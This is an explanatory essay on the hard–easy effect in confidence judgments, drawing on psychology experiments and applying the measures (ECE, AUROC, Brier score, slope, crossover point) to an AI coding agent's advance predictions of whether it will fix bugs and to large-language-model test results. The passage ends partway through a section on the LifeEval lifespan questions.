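# AI systems' predictions of their own success: the hard–easy pattern and its use in allocating work and trust

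## Advance predictions, calibration and the hard–easy effect in people

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open a software project's files, run the tests and change the code without a person directing each step. Suppose a team gives such an agent a bug report and, before any work begins, asks for the probability that it will fix the bug. The agent estimates 72%. The team then has to decide whether to assign the bug to the agent or to an engineer.

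Psychologists have long known that people tend to overestimate their chances of success on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. They call this the hard–easy effect. If AI systems err in the same way, the 72% prediction is probably too high for a difficult bug and too low for a trivial one, and no single correction will suit both. The questions are therefore whether the error in such predictions changes with difficulty, and whether the predictions are still good enough to sort work by despite their errors.

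The 72% is an *advance estimate*, a probability of success stated before the attempt. If the team had let the agent change the code first and then asked how likely the change was to be correct, it would have got an *after-the-fact estimate*. An after-the-fact estimate can draw on more information, because there is finished work to inspect, but it comes too late to help decide who should do the job. Most of what psychologists know about confidence comes from after-the-fact estimates, so it may not apply fully to advance ones.

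### Measuring the estimates

Suppose the team collects the agent's advance estimates for ten bugs and then lets it attempt all ten. The numbers are invented.

| Bug | Advance estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | solved |
| 2 | 76% | solved |
| 3 | 72% | solved |
| 4 | 68% | failed |
| 5 | 64% | solved |
| 6 | 60% | failed |
| 7 | 56% | failed |
| 8 | 52% | solved |
| 9 | 48% | failed |
| 10 | 44% | failed |

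The agent's estimates average 62%, but it solved five of the ten bugs, a success rate of 50%. The difference of 12 percentage points is its *overconfidence*. If the average estimate were lower than the success rate, the difference would be negative and would be called *underconfidence*.

A single row shows little about whether its forecast was right. The agent solved bug 3, which was given 72%, and failed on bug 4, which was given 68%, but neither result shows that the probability was right or wrong. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) explains that a judge who gives one statement a probability of 0.7 has not been proved wrong if it turns out false, but if he gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with his assessments. He lacks *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.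 When a calibrated forecaster gives tasks a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them succeed.

AI researchers usually summarize calibration with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, they group tasks with similar estimates, take the absolute difference between the average estimate and the success rate in each group, and average these gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here two groups are enough. The five bugs with the highest estimates average 72%, and the agent solved four of them, or 80%, which is a gap of 8 points. The five with the lowest estimates average 52%, and the agent solved one, or 20%, which is a gap of 32 points. The ECE is therefore 20 points. Psychologists were computing the same quantity in 1961 under the name mean absolute discrepancy, and Lichtenstein and colleagues complained that neither it nor the alternative measures distinguished overconfidence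 from underconfidence.

The overall figure of 12 points of overconfidence understates the errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the ten bugs, 8 points of underconfidence at the top offset part of the overconfidence at the bottom. Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* gives a more extreme example, in which someone is 60% confident on half of a set of questions and 100% confident on the other half, and gets 80% right in both halves. Average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, but every estimate is off by 20 points.

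Calibration concerns the size of the estimates. A separate property, *discrimination*, is how well they rank the tasks that will succeed above those that will not. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five solved and five failed bugs make 25 pairs. Bugs 1, 2 and 3 each outrank all five failures, bug 5 outranks four of them, and bug 8 outranks two, so the solved bug ranks higher in 21 of the 25 pairs and the AUROC is 0.84.

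A forecaster can be well calibrated but poor at ranking tasks, or the reverse. One who knows that the agent solves half of all bugs could state 50% every time. All the forecasts then fall into one group, where the estimate and the success rate are both 50%, so the ECE is zero. But every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the team learns nothing about which bugs to hand over. A second forecaster might state 99% for the five bugs that the agent goes on to solve and 90% for the five on which it fails. This forecaster ranks the bugs perfectly but is very badly calibrated, since the agent solved none of the bugs rated at 90%.

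| Forecaster | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 62% | 20 points | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99% or 90% | 94.5% | 45.5 points | 1.00 | 0.41 |

The last column holds a measure that mixes the two properties. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability (written as a number from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so that lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in the early 1970s how to take it apart, and Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce his formula. Put all tasks with the same stated probability in one group. Let group *t* contain *nₜ* of the *N* tasks, with stated probability *rₜ* and success rate *cₜ*, and let *c* be the success rate over all tasks. Then

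Brier score = *c*(1 − *c*) + (1/*N*) Σ *nₜ*(*rₜ* − *cₜ*)² − (1/*N*) Σ *nₜ*(*cₜ* − *c*)²

The term *c*(1 − *c*) depends only on how often the tasks succeed. The sum that Murphy adds is a penalty for bad calibration. The sum that he subtracts, which he called resolution, is a credit for sorting tasks into groups with different success rates. The forecaster who always states 50% gets 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25. The perfect ranker gets 0.25 + 0.405 − 0.25 = 0.405, which is worse. The Brier score alone therefore rates the constant 50% forecast above one that sorts the bugs perfectly, even though the constant forecast cannot help anyone choose between two bugs.

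The forecasts rank differently when judged by how well they help the team assign bugs. Suppose the team sets a *threshold* of 60%, giving the agent the bugs at or above it and an engineer the rest. With the agent's own estimates, the agent gets six bugs and solves four. With the constant 50%, it gets none. With the forecasts of 99% and 90%, it gets all ten and fails on half. But if the team has kept records of how often the agent succeeded at each of those two numbers, it can raise the threshold to 95% and sort every bug correctly. No threshold can separate the bugs when every forecast is 50%. People who use forecasts can often correct bad calibration themselves, but they can't correct a lack of discrimination, because the forecasts don't contain the information needed to tell likely successes from likely failures.

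The ten bugs do not yet show the hard–easy pattern, although the underconfidence in the upper half of the table and the overconfidence in the lower half resemble it. The agent's estimates determine those halves, but the pattern concerns tasks grouped by difficulty, so testing it requires a separate measure of difficulty. Psychologists have mostly used the share of people who get an item right, or have deliberately made easy and hard tests.

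### Confidence in single answers

The experiments from which the effect is best known are those of Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, two psychologists then in Oregon, who published them in 1977. In one of them, as Plous recounts, people looked at 12 children's drawings, judged whether each came from Europe or Asia, and gave the probability that the judgment was right. They were right 53% of the time, hardly better than a coin, and their confidence averaged 68%. In another, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They got 47% right and were 65% confident. (The stocks were a prediction about the market, but the estimate was still an after-the-fact one in the sense used here: people first chose an answer and then rated it.)

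Both tasks were close to impossible, and alone they would show only that people are overconfident. Underconfidence appeared on general-knowledge questions such as "absinthe is (a) a precious stone or (b) a liqueur", for which people picked an answer and gave a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into easy and hard by the proportion of people who answered correctly, and the people into best and worst by their scores. The best-informed people were clearly underconfident on the easiest questions, and the worst-informed were clearly overconfident on the hardest.

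The result was essentially the same when the two psychologists put hard and easy questions in separate tests, giving 50 hard questions to a new group of 48 people and 50 easy ones to another group of 45. Each person in the earlier experiment had taken a single long test that mixed the two kinds. The earlier result might therefore have been an artefact, since a question may seem hard or easy only in comparison with the questions around it.

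Across 16 of their experiments, Lichtenstein and colleagues report, accuracy ran from 43% to 92% while average confidence ran only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91. This is a curious combination and it recurs throughout the subject: people knew very well which tests were harder, and lowered their confidence when they should have, but by much too little. A convenient measure of this is the *slope*, the amount by which stated probability rises when the true chance of success rises by one unit. Someone whose confidence kept pace with difficulty would have a slope of 1. Here a spread of 49 points in accuracy went with a spread of 21 points in confidence, which suggests a slope somewhere around 0.4. (Some of the flatness is built into the design, since nobody could state less than 50%.)

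When the slope is below 1, the line of stated probabilities usually crosses the line of true ones at a *crossover point*. People are overconfident below this point and underconfident above it. Plous puts it at about 80% correct for the 1977 experiments. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), who argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that much of the effect is statistical rather than psychological, put it at about 75%. Both figures are well above 50%, so the typical person is still overconfident on a test of middling difficulty.

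Knowing more about a subject improves calibration, though apparently only because it makes the questions easier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked two groups to tell European from American handwriting after studying ten samples, which were labeled for only one group. That group got 71% right, compared with 51% for the other, and was much better calibrated. But when psychology graduate students answered 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge, and happened to get 76% of both right, they were no better calibrated in their own field.

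The hard–easy pattern also appears outside trivia. In a 1960 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, Clarke played one of five words through headphones against background noise, and five listeners named the word and rated their confidence. The listeners had twelve practice tests and scored themselves after each. They looked well calibrated over all the words together, but they were overconfident about the words that were hard to make out and underconfident about the clear ones. People can therefore be well calibrated overall and still show the hard–easy pattern, which an investigator will miss without separating the tasks by difficulty.

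Some people are better calibrated. Weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely match how often it rains, and Plous also cites expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers. All of them regularly and quickly find out whether they were right.

### Estimates of a whole score

People can also estimate how many questions in a set they got right, which is different from rating their confidence in each answer and adding up the ratings. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) argue that measuring confidence in single answers confuses *overestimation*, thinking that one did better than one did, with *overprecision*, being too sure of one's beliefs. When a question has two possible answers, someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur also overestimates his performance on that question. Estimates of a whole score allow the two errors to be distinguished. A student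 who is quite certain that he got five or six out of ten right, when he got nine, is overprecise but underestimates his score. The 72% for a single bug corresponds to a rating of one item, while an estimate of how many of the next hundred bugs the agent will fix would correspond to an estimate of a whole score.

Moore and Healy gave 82 students at Carnegie Mellon University 18 ten-question quizzes, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics, from science to sport. After every quiz, the students estimated the probability of each possible score from 0 to 10, and the experimenters paid them by a rule under which honest answers earn the most on average. These answers give an average estimated score.

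| Quiz | Actual score | Estimated score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

The effect is there in both directions, but it is small, and lopsided. From the hard quizzes to the easy ones the actual score rose by 8.15 points and the estimate by 7.14, a slope of nearly 0.9. People who have just finished a quiz know a good deal about how it went. What they did not do was improve: over 18 rounds, with their true score revealed after each, the errors showed no steady decline. And they were too sure of their estimates at every level of difficulty, including the easy quizzes, where the estimates themselves were too low. Just after a quiz, the ranges that by the students' own probabilities should have contained the true score nine times in ten contained it about 86% of the time, a modest shortfall. (That figure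 also counts their estimates of another participant's score.)

The students had also guessed their score *before* each quiz, when they knew nothing specific about it. These guesses averaged 5.36, close to their actual average of 5.16 over all the quizzes. As a group, they were much like the forecaster who always states the average. A guess of 5.36 is 3.5 points too low for the typical easy quiz and more than 4.6 too high for the typical hard one, so not knowing the difficulty alone produces a far larger hard–easy effect than any misjudgment made after the quiz.

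The same experiment measured this effect separately from *overplacement*, the mistaken belief that one did better than other people, and the two ran in opposite directions. On hard quizzes, the students overestimated their own scores but underrated themselves against a randomly chosen earlier participant by 1.36 points. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores but overrated themselves against others by 0.48 points.

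### Predictions made before the task

The team with the bug needs a probability after somebody has looked at the work but before it starts, and neither set of experiments quite matches that situation. The closest is an experiment in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017). In it, 410 people in Paris and Montreal solved anagrams at three levels of increasing difficulty, and had to solve two thirds of the anagrams at a level to pass it. After a one-minute demonstration with sample anagrams and their solutions, and before the first round, each participant stated their chance of passing each level, from 0 to 100.

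The first level was easy, and 87% of people passed it, but on average they had put their chance of passing at 77%. A little experience did not help. Among the 207 participants who could not choose how the difficulty would rise later, the average estimate for the first level fell to 71% after four of its nine rounds. They had been solving fewer anagrams in each round and took this as a bad sign.

At the two harder levels, people overestimated their chances instead. Before starting, the same 207 people gave themselves about a 60% chance of passing the second level, but only 51, a quarter, passed. They gave themselves a little over a 40% chance at the third level. Only about 70 of all 410 participants attempted that level, so no more than 17% can have passed. From the first level to the second, stated chances fell by about 18 points, while the success rate fell by more than 60.

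These figures somewhat overstate the effect. Participants who passed a level could stop and take the money, and anyone who stopped after the first level was counted as not having passed the second, though he might have. Those who went on were asked again just before the second level, and they were also overconfident, but by less. For some, the difficulty rose steeply, with the whole increase at the second level; for others, it rose gradually. On the steep path, people put their chance of passing at 60% and 31% passed; on the gradual path, they put it at 56% and 43% passed. The group with the harder task was, if anything, slightly more confident, although the difference in confidence is small enough to be chance. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues conclude that people hardly notice differences in difficulty between future tasks unless these are glaring. The results call for some caution because participants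 earned nothing for accurate estimates, and the software rejected any set of estimates that rose from an easier level to a harder one. This rule kept the estimates in roughly the right order, but it cannot have produced underconfidence at one level and overconfidence at the next.

The experiment also bears on the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the finding that the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues regard this difference between people as a consequence of the hard–easy effect, which is a difference between tasks, because a given task is harder for someone with less skill. During the first level, the weakest third of participants put their chance of passing the second at 45%, but only 4% of them passed it. The error cost them money, since about 55 of them turned down a guaranteed €10 to attempt the second level, where failure would leave them with €4,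 and only five of those passed.

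## Why estimates that respond weakly to difficulty produce the pattern

Suppose the team somehow knew the coding agent's true chance of fixing each bug. Call it *p*, and call the agent's advance estimate *c*, both written as numbers from 0 to 1. The simplest way for estimates to follow difficulty is along a straight line:

*c* = *a* + *b*·*p*

Here *a* is the estimate that the agent gives to a bug it has no chance of fixing, and *b* is the slope. Subtracting *p* from both sides gives the overconfidence at each level of difficulty:

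*c* − *p* = *a* − (1 − *b*)*p*

When *b* is below 1, overconfidence shrinks as the bugs get easier and reaches zero at the crossover point, *p* = *a*/(1 − *b*). With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.5, this point is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

| True chance | Estimate | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | +35 |
| 40% | 60% | +20 |
| 70% | 75% | +5 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

Two researchers could study this agent and publish results that look contradictory. One uses a benchmark on which the agent's chance of success is never above 70%, and reports that it is overconfident at every level of difficulty. The other uses a company's backlog, which includes many trivial bugs, and reports the hard–easy pattern. Both are right, and the agent has the same *a* and *b* in both studies. A finding of overconfidence at every level is evidence against the pattern only if some of the tasks were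 easy enough to lie beyond the crossover point.

A slope below 1 does not guarantee that there is such a point. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, the agent is overconfident about everything except certain successes. If *a* is 0, it is underconfident about everything it has any chance of doing. The hard–easy pattern requires *a* to lie between 0 and 1 − *b*. (Some psychologists use "hard–easy effect" more loosely, for any decline in overconfidence as tasks get easier.)

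It helps to write the line another way. If *m* is the crossover point, then

*c* = *b*·*p* + (1 − *b*)·*m*

so the estimate is a weighted average of the true chance and a fixed number. An agent with a slope of 0.5 behaves as if it gave equal weight to the bug in front of it and to a standing figure of 80%. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the agent can tell about the bug.

### A calibrated forecaster can show the pattern

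Suppose the team has 400 bugs, half easy and half hard. The agent has a 90% chance of fixing each easy bug and a 30% chance of fixing each hard one. It cannot tell directly which kind a bug is, but each bug report contains a clue that indicates the right kind 75% of the time.

The clue points to "easy" for 150 of the easy bugs and 50 of the hard ones. The agent will fix about 135 of the first group and 15 of the second, or 150 out of 200, so the right estimate after this clue is 75%. The clue points to "hard" for 50 easy bugs and 150 hard ones. The agent will fix about 45 of each, or 90 out of 200, so the right estimate is 45%. An agent that estimates 75% when the clue points to "easy" and 45% when it points to "hard" is perfectly calibrated.

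The same bugs can also be sorted by their real difficulty. Of the easy bugs, 150 got an estimate of 75% and 50 got 45%, so the average estimate was 67.5%, while the success rate was 90%. The hard bugs got an average estimate of 52.5%, while the success rate was 30%. The agent is underconfident on the easy bugs and overconfident on the hard ones, by 22.5 points in each case. Its slope is 0.25, and the crossover point is 60%, its success rate over all 400 bugs.

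No other pair of estimates would remove the pattern. To average 90% on the easy bugs and 30% on the hard ones, the agent would have to state an impossible 120% after one clue and 0% after the other. Only a better clue helps. The slope in this example is (2*q* − 1)², where *q* is the share of clues that are right, so even a clue that is right 90% of the time gives a slope of just 0.64.

How the team should use a 75% estimate therefore depends on what else it knows about the bug. An engineer who can see that the bug is trivial should raise the estimate, but one who knows only the agent's estimate should keep it, because the agent fixes 75% of the bugs to which it gives that estimate.

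Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, traced the effect to this gap between what the experimenter knows and what the subject knows. In the standard perception task they considered, an observer watches a cloud of moving dots and says whether they drift left or right overall. The share of dots that move together changes at random from trial to trial. When no dots move together, the observer is right half the time by definition. But chance movements always favor one direction a little, so even an ideal observer will be more than 50% sure of the answer, and will look overconfident to an experimenter who knows that no dots were moving together.

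When Drugowitsch and colleagues simulated such an observer, its accuracy varied widely with difficulty while its average confidence hardly changed. Its confidence was perfectly calibrated when trials of all difficulties were pooled. When they gave the observer a wrong idea of how difficult trials tend to be, it was miscalibrated even on the pooled trials. This miscalibration is a real error, since the observer's probabilities no longer match frequencies in any grouping.

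Animals' behavior fits an account of this kind. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, modeled two monkeys that performed the dots task and, on half the trials, could take a small certain reward instead of a larger one that depended on a correct answer. The monkeys took the safe reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. A model that updated its beliefs by the rules of probability, but was not given the strength of the motion on each trial, predicted their choices and produced the hard–easy effect. The effect therefore needs no separate flaw in how monkeys judge confidence, though this doesn't prove that they reason as the model does. In both studies the confidence concerned a decision already made, but the 400 bugs show that the argument works equally well for advance estimates.

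### Sorting tasks by their outcomes

Labeling tasks as hard or easy by their outcomes can produce a cruder version of the pattern by itself. In many studies, a system gets one attempt at each task. If the failures are then labeled hard and the successes easy, the success rate is 0% on the hard tasks and 100% on the easy ones, so any forecaster who is ever unsure will look overconfident about the hard tasks and underconfident about the easy ones.

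The table shows the size of the distortion on the 400 bugs by comparing the agent that has only the clue with one that knows its exact chance of success on each bug and states it, either 90% or 30%. Each cell gives overconfidence in percentage points, first for the easier group and then for the harder one.

| How the bugs are sorted and scored | Agent that knows every chance | Agent with the 75% clue |
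|---|---|---|
| Sorted by true difficulty | 0 and 0 | −22.5 and +22.5 |
| Sorted and scored by the same attempt | −25 and +37.5 | −36 and +54 |
| Sorted by one attempt, scored by another | 0 and 0 | −11 and +17 |

The middle row shows a strong hard–easy pattern for an agent that makes no errors at all. One remedy, shown in the last row, is to use the first attempt to group the bugs and a second, independent attempt to measure the success rate. This removes the false pattern. The real pattern remains but is weaker, because a single attempt is a poor guide to difficulty and puts many bugs in the wrong group. Using several attempts to group the bugs would weaken it less.

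The other remedy is to define difficulty without using the system's own results. Researchers might sort bugs by how long engineers needed to fix them, or by how often other systems succeeded. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, went further and asked models about human lifespans, for which official life tables give the true probabilities. An outside measure may poorly reflect difficulty for a model, since tasks that are hard for people can be easy for it, but the only consequence is that the groups differ little in success rate.

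The same artefact affects whole tests, though less visibly. Juslin and colleagues illustrate it with four invented sets of questions. On each set, a person's true accuracy and confidence are both 75%, so the person is neither overconfident nor underconfident. By chance, measured accuracy comes out at 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. The person seems underconfident by 5 points on the two "easy" sets and overconfident by 5 points on the two "hard" ones, and the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1. This happens because measured accuracy is used both to gauge difficulty and to calculate overconfidence, where it is subtracted from confidence. A lucky score therefore makes a set look easier and the person look less overconfident. Klayman and colleagues had published a solution in 1999, which is to split each set in two and measure difficulty on one half and overconfidence on the other.

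### The dispute over the human effect

By the early 1990s most psychologists took the hard–easy effect to be a fact about how people think. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) pointed out in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* that two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions. Researchers who sorted judgments by the true probability found that people's estimates were too cautious, while those who sorted by the stated probability found them too extreme. Erev and colleagues reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. They explained this with a model in which people start from a true judgment but report it with random error.

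A set of estimates can be too low for easy tasks and too high for hard ones, even when its high estimates are too high and its low estimates are too low. In an invented example, an agent has a 90% chance of fixing each of 100 easy bugs and a 10% chance of fixing each of 100 hard ones. It can tell the two groups apart, but for a fifth of the bugs in each group it reports the wrong one of these two numbers. Its estimates average 74% on the easy bugs and 26% on the hard ones, which is the hard–easy pattern. The 100 bugs it rated at 90% are 80 easy ones and 20 hard ones, and it will fix 74 of them on average, so its high estimates are too high. It will fix an average of 26 of the 100 bugs it rated at 10%, so its low estimates are too low.

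Random error pushes the slope below 1 because a probability scale has ends. A person who is certain of an answer can err only downwards, and a person who is guessing on a question with two answers, where nobody states less than 50%, can err only upwards. If errors were equally likely in both directions, they would cancel on average and leave the slope at 1. Juslin and colleagues estimated from nearly 40,000 answers collected in their laboratory that the typical error was about 14 points. They calculated that errors of this size alone would make people overconfident by 6 points where they are right half the time and underconfident by 6 points where they are always right.

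They then checked how much of the effect remained without the artefacts. In 17 of their own data sets, overconfidence fell by 0.63 for each unit increase in accuracy, which corresponds to a slope of 0.37 in the linear model.

| Correction | Slope |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 |
| For the ends of the scale | 0.59 |
| For using accuracy twice | 0.58 |
| For both | 0.80 |

The data are less decisive than Juslin and colleagues' conclusion that the effect had almost vanished. The 95% confidence interval for the last slope runs from 0.53 to 1.07, a range that includes both no effect and a considerable one. The researchers themselves warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another.

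Their second argument, which seems stronger, is about how questions are chosen. Quiz writers like surprising facts, so rules of thumb that work well in ordinary life often give the wrong answer to their questions. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of questions selected in the usual way with 35 sets drawn at random from a defined domain, such as all the countries of the world. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence fell from 9 points to 1. Part of this difference reflects difficulty, but when they compared only hard sets of equal accuracy (65%), overconfidence was still 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones. A benchmark built by keeping the tasks that earlier AI systems had failed would bias a test of newer systems in the same way.

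Moore and Healy gave the effect a rational explanation. A student who finishes a quiz has an impression of how it went, and this impression is unbiased but imprecise. She also had an expectation before she began. The best estimate of her score lies between the two:

estimated score = *w* · prior expectation + (1 − *w*) · impression

If the quantities follow normal distributions, the correct weight *w* on the prior expectation is the variance of the error in the impression divided by the total variance of the impression. (The formula printed in the article is evidently a mistake, because it gives the prior expectation some weight even when the impression contains no error.) This is the linear model again, with slope 1 − *w* and the prior expectation as the crossover point. A student who does unexpectedly well suspects that luck or a trick question made her impression too favorable, so she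 guesses too low. The same reasoning makes her guess too high after a hard quiz.

Moore and Healy's quiz experiment supports this account on several points. A regression of the students' estimates gave a weight of 0.86 to the actual score and 0.08 to the score expected before the quiz. As predicted, students who were more uncertain underestimated more on easy quizzes and overestimated more on hard ones. The account also predicts that the crossover point should fall at the expected score, which was 5.36 out of 10, but it came out near 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people can tell more reliably how they did on an easy quiz than on a hard one. This is plausible, but if so, a single straight line is only an approximation.

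Lévy-Garboua and colleagues object that accounts of this sort describe how people learn from doing a task, so they cannot explain errors made before people start, such as those in their anagram experiment. They propose that doubt causes these errors. Someone who thinks success is likely imagines reasons they might fail, treats those reasons as evidence, and lowers the estimate. Someone who thinks success is unlikely imagines reasons they might succeed and raises it. The objection holds against Moore and Healy's model as they wrote it, but not against Bayesian explanations in general, because the clue in the 400 bugs arrives before any attempt and produces the same errors. Both explanations predict the results of the anagram experiment, so it cannot show which is right.

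Grouping estimates by stated probability can distinguish forecasters who make the best use of poor information from those who exaggerate their doubts, and can distinguish both from random error. The first group is calibrated. The second group knows more than its estimates reflect, so the outcomes it rates as likely happen even more often than it predicts.

| Source of the low slope | Tasks sorted by true chance | Tasks sorted by estimate |
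|---|---|---|
| Poor information, well used | hard–easy pattern | calibrated |
| Random error in the report | hard–easy pattern | high estimates too high, low ones too low |
| Exaggerated doubt | hard–easy pattern | high estimates too low, low ones too high |

That such different forecasters all show the pattern is the main point of Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*. Let *d* be the success rate on each of several tests and *f* the average confidence. Then the covariance of success rate and overconfidence is

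cov(*d*, *f* − *d*) = cov(*d*, *f*) − var(*d*)

This is negative exactly when cov(*d*, *f*)/var(*d*), the slope fitted to the measured scores, is below 1. A student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, giving numbers unrelated to the questions, meets this condition. So does a judge who states the exact probability for every question, because chance raises some scores and lowers others while the judge's confidence does not change. Merkle calculates that the variance of random error in a judge's reports would have to be at least three to five times what it is in real people before the effect disappeared, and concludes that the effect is no evidence about the quality of a judge or about how people form confidence.

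Merkle's calculation assumes that the questions for every test come from the same pool, so the tests differ in difficulty only by chance. If the tests differ in true difficulty, a perfect judge's slope approaches 1 as they get longer. Suppose such a judge takes many tests, a third of them with a true success rate of 20%, a third with 50% and a third with 80%. The fitted slope is about 0.76 with ten questions per test and about 0.97 with a hundred. The mere presence of the effect is therefore almost worthless as evidence, as Merkle argues, but chance in the scores does not explain a slope of 0.4 on long tests of very different difficulty.

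Others still argue that people are also biased in the ordinary sense. Griffin and Tversky argued in 1992 that people attend to how striking the evidence is and neglect how reliable it is, and they found overconfidence even on questions about American states drawn at random. Juslin and colleagues reply that people got only 49% to 68% of those questions right, a range in which the artefacts alone produce overconfidence. They propose a stricter test, which is that a real bias towards overconfidence should also appear where accuracy is above 75%. They found no study with randomly drawn two-choice questions that met it.

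The best evidence for a remaining bias comes from the guesses that Moore and Healy's students made before each quiz. Their ranges should have contained the true score about 90% of the time, but did so 55% of the time. Poor information can't explain this, because a person who knows little should give a wide range. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain it either.

In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, Dorst (2020) questions the standard both sides use. He imagines an urn with 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Somebody will draw one coin and toss it 100 times. The rational estimate for each toss is a 60% chance of heads, but heads will come up either every time or never, so a rational person is certain to be badly miscalibrated. Dorst argues that researchers should therefore work out how far a rational person would depart from perfect calibration on a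 given test, and compare people with that. This seems right for the hard–easy effect. The 400 bugs are a small example of such a calculation. Given the clue, the rational slope is 0.25, and only a slope clearly different from that would indicate a fault.

### Showing the pattern in a machine

A study of an AI system can avoid most of these difficulties more easily than a study of people, because the system can attempt a task again with no memory of the first try. Researchers could record the system's estimate for each task before it makes ten separate attempts, then use five attempts to measure difficulty and the other five to measure success. The tasks must include some that the system almost always solves, or the study cannot detect underconfidence. They should also come from many projects. If they all came from one project whose software the system could not get to run, it would fail every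 task, just as every toss of Dorst's double-tailed coin lands tails.

Evaluations should report overconfidence at each level of difficulty, along with the slope and the crossover point. Expected calibration error cannot replace these measures, because it would be zero for the agent with the 75% clue. Michael and colleagues report a coefficient that relates overconfidence to difficulty. In the linear model, this coefficient is roughly 1 − *b*.

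To find out why the slope is low, researchers can group the tasks by estimate and ask the system for each estimate several times. If it gives the same number every time, random error in reporting is not the cause. Researchers can also train a simple statistical model to predict success from the same task descriptions and test it on new tasks. If the model's predictions follow difficulty much more closely than the system's, the descriptions contained information that the system did not use.

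## Experiments with test questions

Test questions are useful for studying confidence because a program can mark thousands of answers. A model also gets some sets of questions nearly all right and others mostly wrong, so both halves of the hard–easy pattern can appear. The drawback is that most of these experiments collect after-the-fact estimates, because the model states its confidence along with its answer.

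### Confidence stated with the answer

Michael and colleagues put six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. On the multiple-choice sets, the prompt asked for up to 100 words of reasoning, then an answer, then a probability for every option. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%. (Weighting the results for the separate sets by their numbers of questions gives about 81% and 72%, so the published levels are hard to reproduce, but the gap of 9 points is the same.)

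The averages below come from the published figures for each of the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | judge whether a supplied answer is correct | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| LifeEval | guess a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false questions | 82% | 92% | +10 |
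| SAT-EN | questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| SciQ | school science | 96% | 91% | −5 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Differences in accuracy of 40 points are far too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers registered their main analyses before collecting data but added this comparison of hard and easy sets afterwards, and the sets differ in more than difficulty. Confidence was 10 points lower on the SAT-EN reading passages than on the BoolQ true-or-false questions, even though accuracy was 12 points higher. The prompt format may partly explain this. On BoolQ a model gave a single number for its answer, while on SAT-EN it had to divide 100% among four options, so any points it gave to wrong options reduced its confidence in the right one.

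The logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison, because the same questions were easy for some models and hard for others. Four models got 95% to 97% of them right, and their confidence averaged 94%. The other seven got 37% right on average, but their confidence still averaged 78%. Accuracy differed by 59 points between the two groups and confidence by only 16, a slope of about 0.27. The puzzles were hard for the second group because those models lacked the skill to solve them, just as a coding agent may lack the skill to fix a particular bug. The set is small because the researchers kept only the 86 questions, out of 230, that every model had answered in a usable form.

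### Lifespans with known probabilities

To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval. One of its questions tells the model that an American man has lived at least 25 years, and asks how old he will be when he dies and how certain the model is that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. Suppose the model guesses 78 and states 35%. Official life tables give the chance *qᵢ* that a man who reaches age *i* will die at that age. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each year from 25 onwards gives *Sᵢ*, the chance that he reaches age *i* at all. The true probability that the guess is close enough is the sum over the ages from 73 to 83:

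*p* = Σ *Sᵢqᵢ*

If *p* were 30%, the model would be overconfident by 5 points. Each guess is scored by its probability and not by one person's outcome, so luck in the outcomes cannot create a false hard–easy pattern.

The researchers varied the person's sex, the age already reached and the permitted margin of error, which was 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess would be correct. The models guessed well, with average scores from 48% to 55% out of a possible 56.8%. Their confidence varied much more than their scores.

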